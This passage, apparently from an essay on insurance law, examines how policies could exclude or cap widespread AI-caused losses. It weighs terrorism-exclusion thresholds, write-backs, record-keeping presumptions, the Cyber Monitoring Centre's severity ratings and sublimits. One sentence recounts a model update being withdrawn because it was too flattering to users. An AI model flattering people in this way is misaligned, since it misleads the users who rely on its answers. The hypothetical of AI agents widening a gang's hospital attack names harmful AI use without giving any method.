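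The regulators' reason for choosing $25 million is less convincing, because it concerned a loss to one insurer, while the exclusion counted losses across the whole market. Thomas reports that a loss of that size would have threatened the solvency of 886 insurers, or 44% of the companies writing commercial property and casualty insurance. But an attack could pass the threshold while costing each of 50 insurers only about half a million dollars. Once total losses passed the threshold, the exclusion removed all of them, including the first $25 million.

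ISO's *Limited Exclusion of Acts of Terrorism (Other Than Certified Acts of Terrorism)* (2002) solves some of the counting problems. It counts damage toward the threshold if that damage would have been insured without terrorism exclusions. Otherwise the clause would be circular, because passing the threshold would remove the cover, so the damage would no longer be insured and the total would fall back below the threshold. It also treats attacks within 72 hours as one incident if they appear to be coordinated or to share a purpose or leadership.

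An AI exclusion could copy the first rule but not really the second. A bomb does most of its damage in one place, so adjusters can soon tell whether the damage will pass $25 million. The double payments happen at 40,000 firms over several weeks, and some firms may not notice until their annual audit. ISO's form also doesn't specify who totals the damage or by when. Thomas argued that the costs of applying the terrorism exclusion could seriously reduce the savings from it and might exceed them. An AI exclusion would probably cost more to apply, because somebody would have to establish AI's role as well as the total damage.

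A drafter can avoid the counting by leaving the threshold vague, as the cyber war clauses do with "major detrimental impact". Allens thinks the clauses' drafters took the phrase from British guidance on protecting national infrastructure but left out the explanation that the guidance gives.

### Trying to repair the clauses

The technology clause excludes too much, and the obvious fix is a write-back that restores cover for any loss that would have happened without AI. This works when a source that doesn't involve AI contains the same mistake, as when a bakery's chatbot and its printed label both fail to list walnuts as an ingredient.

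It works badly for the faulty update. An engineer writing the update by hand might have made the same mistake, a different one or none, and in California the airline would probably have to prove which. If the gang could have attacked only 30 hospitals without AI, and the agents let it reach 2,000, the hospitals' dispute would be even stranger, because each would want to show that it would have been one of the 30.

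A write-back for any output that a person approved would restore cover for the AI-drafted update. But it would also restore cover for the double payments at every firm where a clerk clicked "approve". A company could also keep its cover by having one employee approve 600 changes a day without reading them.

ISO's terrorism forms use a much simpler test. The 2002 form restores cover for direct fire damage, but not for the income a business loses while its building is closed. A later version, ISO (2007), restores this cover only if the policy's schedule includes it. An adjuster can recognise a fire without asking how it would have started otherwise. A similar exception could be useful in an AI exclusion for factories with AI-controlled kilns, but it would not correct any of the wrong results because none of the seven losses is mainly a fire.

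Another repair ties the burden of proof to record-keeping. The policy would list the records that a business must keep, such as what its AI systems receive and produce, what actions they take and who approves them. If the business kept them, the insurer would have to prove that the exclusion applied. If it didn't, the AI would be presumed to have caused the loss unless the business showed otherwise. This would remove the advantage a business gains by not keeping records. Trout and colleagues describe new software frameworks that already record each step of an AI agent's work, including human approvals.

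This would help most with the double payments, since the logs of thousands of firms would show the same error starting after the same update. It would do little for the airline or the hospitals, because the security company holds the records of the faulty update and the gang holds the records of its attack. The presumption should therefore apply only to AI systems that the policyholder runs. Otherwise, an airline could lose its cover because someone else kept poor records. Better logs would also make the technology clause more accurate but no narrower, since an insurer with perfect records could exclude the AI-drafted update every time.

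The trigger could instead be a public act by the model company, such as withdrawing an update, but Leung and colleagues warned that such an event may not match the losses. Trout and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after about a week because users found it too flattering. That episode would have triggered an exclusion based on withdrawals, though it had little to do with the correlated business losses that insurers fear. The exclusion would not apply if a company fixed a costly defect quietly.

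### A named arbiter

Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit body, already rates cyber events on a scale of one to five, similar to the one used for hurricanes. According to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, the insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans launched the centre, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs its technical committee. It rates events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect several organisations, if enough information is available.

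The Centre's method deals with several of the counting problems. It counts every organisation that loses at least £1,000 in its British operations, whether or not it makes a claim, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). Its estimate of the total loss includes lost income and extortion payments but not regulatory fines. Its committee uses polling and incident data, so an insurer would not have to work out the market's losses from its own claims.

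It also aims to rate an event within 30 days, although Computer Weekly reports that this target is not fixed. Thirty days is only slightly longer than the 21 days an American insurer usually has to answer a claim, and the US Treasury was much slower after the Boston bombing.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests that an insurer could exclude Category 5 events, those that hit more than 136,000 organisations and cost more than £5 billion. A policyholder would find a Category 5 exclusion easier to understand than a page of definitions. The paper also suggests that reinsurers or a government backstop could use the same scale.

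The double payments would fall below both figures even if all 40,000 firms were British, so a Category 5 exclusion would leave them covered. An exclusion for Category 3 and above would have removed cover for the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which the Centre put in Category 3, with a cost of £1.9 billion, according to Computer Weekly. Businesses buy cyber insurance for losses like this one, in which an attack on one manufacturer also hurt its suppliers.

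The Centre's figures are also estimates. The Centre put the cost of the 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op at between £270 million and £440 million, so it would have been unclear whether an exclusion with a £350 million threshold applied. A policy should therefore set its threshold by the Centre's category and make the Centre's rating final.

A rating still wouldn't establish whether AI was involved, so the Centre would need the same technical help as an official certifying an AI catastrophe. It would also need to be independent of insurers, who would save money whenever it chose a higher category. A policyholder's lawyer could easily challenge that independence by pointing to the Centre's connection with CFC.

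### Limits in place of an exclusion

Insurers may not need an AI exclusion if their policies already leave most catastrophic losses uncovered. Trout wrote in December 2025 that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap what the insurer pays for each claim. He concluded that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI. He considers this a problem and wants a carefully designed requirement for AI developers to insure against such catastrophes.

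His observation holds fairly well for the largest of the seven losses. Virus exclusions would exclude most property claims arising from the pathogen. ISO's 2002 terrorism exclusion would too, if the policy contained it, because it applies to attacks with pathogenic materials however small the loss.

The grid failure would trigger the infrastructure exclusions in many cyber policies. Some of these exclusions do not apply to infrastructure the policyholder controls, according to notes from the Lloyd's Market Association. Under those, the grid operator would keep its cover, up to its limit, but its customers would lose theirs.

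The hospital attack is harder to exclude. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) counts health services as essential, but it applies to operations by states, and the gang was acting for itself. Policy limits would still cap insurers' losses. If each of the 2,000 hospitals had a $10 million cyber policy, insurers would pay at most $20 billion of the $60 billion loss under those policies.

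None of these exclusions requires the insurer to prove anything about AI, which is a considerable advantage over the draft clauses.

But they do nothing about the double payments. No state, virus or power cut was involved, and a $50,000 claim is far below the usual limit. Trout gives the example of a $5 million limit, which caps the insurer's total payment at $5 million even if one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. The limit works there because all the lawsuits are against one policyholder, but the 40,000 firms have 40,000 separate policies, each with its own limit.

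Policy limits were not designed to contain this kind of loss. Trout estimates from total premiums that the limits on American property and casualty policies add up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion. The insurers' surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, is about $1.1 trillion. Insurers can safely promise roughly 27 to 41 times their surplus only because their customers don't all have losses at once.

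Trout soon stopped treating the existing terms as sufficient. In July 2026, he and his colleagues recommended excluding failures of upstream models and urged insurers to at least exclude the AI catastrophes that their policies silently covered. They called low limits effective but blunt.

An insurer could reduce the accumulation with a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss. A $10,000 sublimit for model failures would cut the insurers' bill for the double payments from $2 billion to $400 million. But it would also cut the payment to a firm whose AI agent made an isolated $50,000 mistake, a loss insurers can comfortably cover.

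The sublimit could instead apply only to widespread events, as Chubb's does. Someone would have to decide whether an event was widespread, but the delay would do less harm than under an exclusion. The insurer could pay every firm $10,000 within 21 days, because it owes that much in either case, and pay the other $40,000 if the event was found not to be widespread. No firm would have to return money, and if the event crossed the threshold, each firm would lose only part of its claim instead of all of it.

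Leung and colleagues expect sublimits for accumulated losses to be among the insurance market's first responses. They cite Munich Re's aiSure as an existing way to manage accumulation without an exclusion. It backs the performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. Each guarantee has a limit, and regular reports can reveal a cluster of failures early. Leung and colleagues also acknowledge that the danger may be smaller than insurers think. If a model company's failure caused widespread losses and the insurance market absorbed them without much disruption, that would count against their view.

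A sublimit for widespread events can be written without mentioning AI, but it would then apply to the faulty update that engineers wrote as well as to the double payments. An airline that lost $5 million from the update would recover only $10,000. Restricting the sublimit to AI would protect the airline, but its insurer would again have to find out whether engineers or an AI had written the code.
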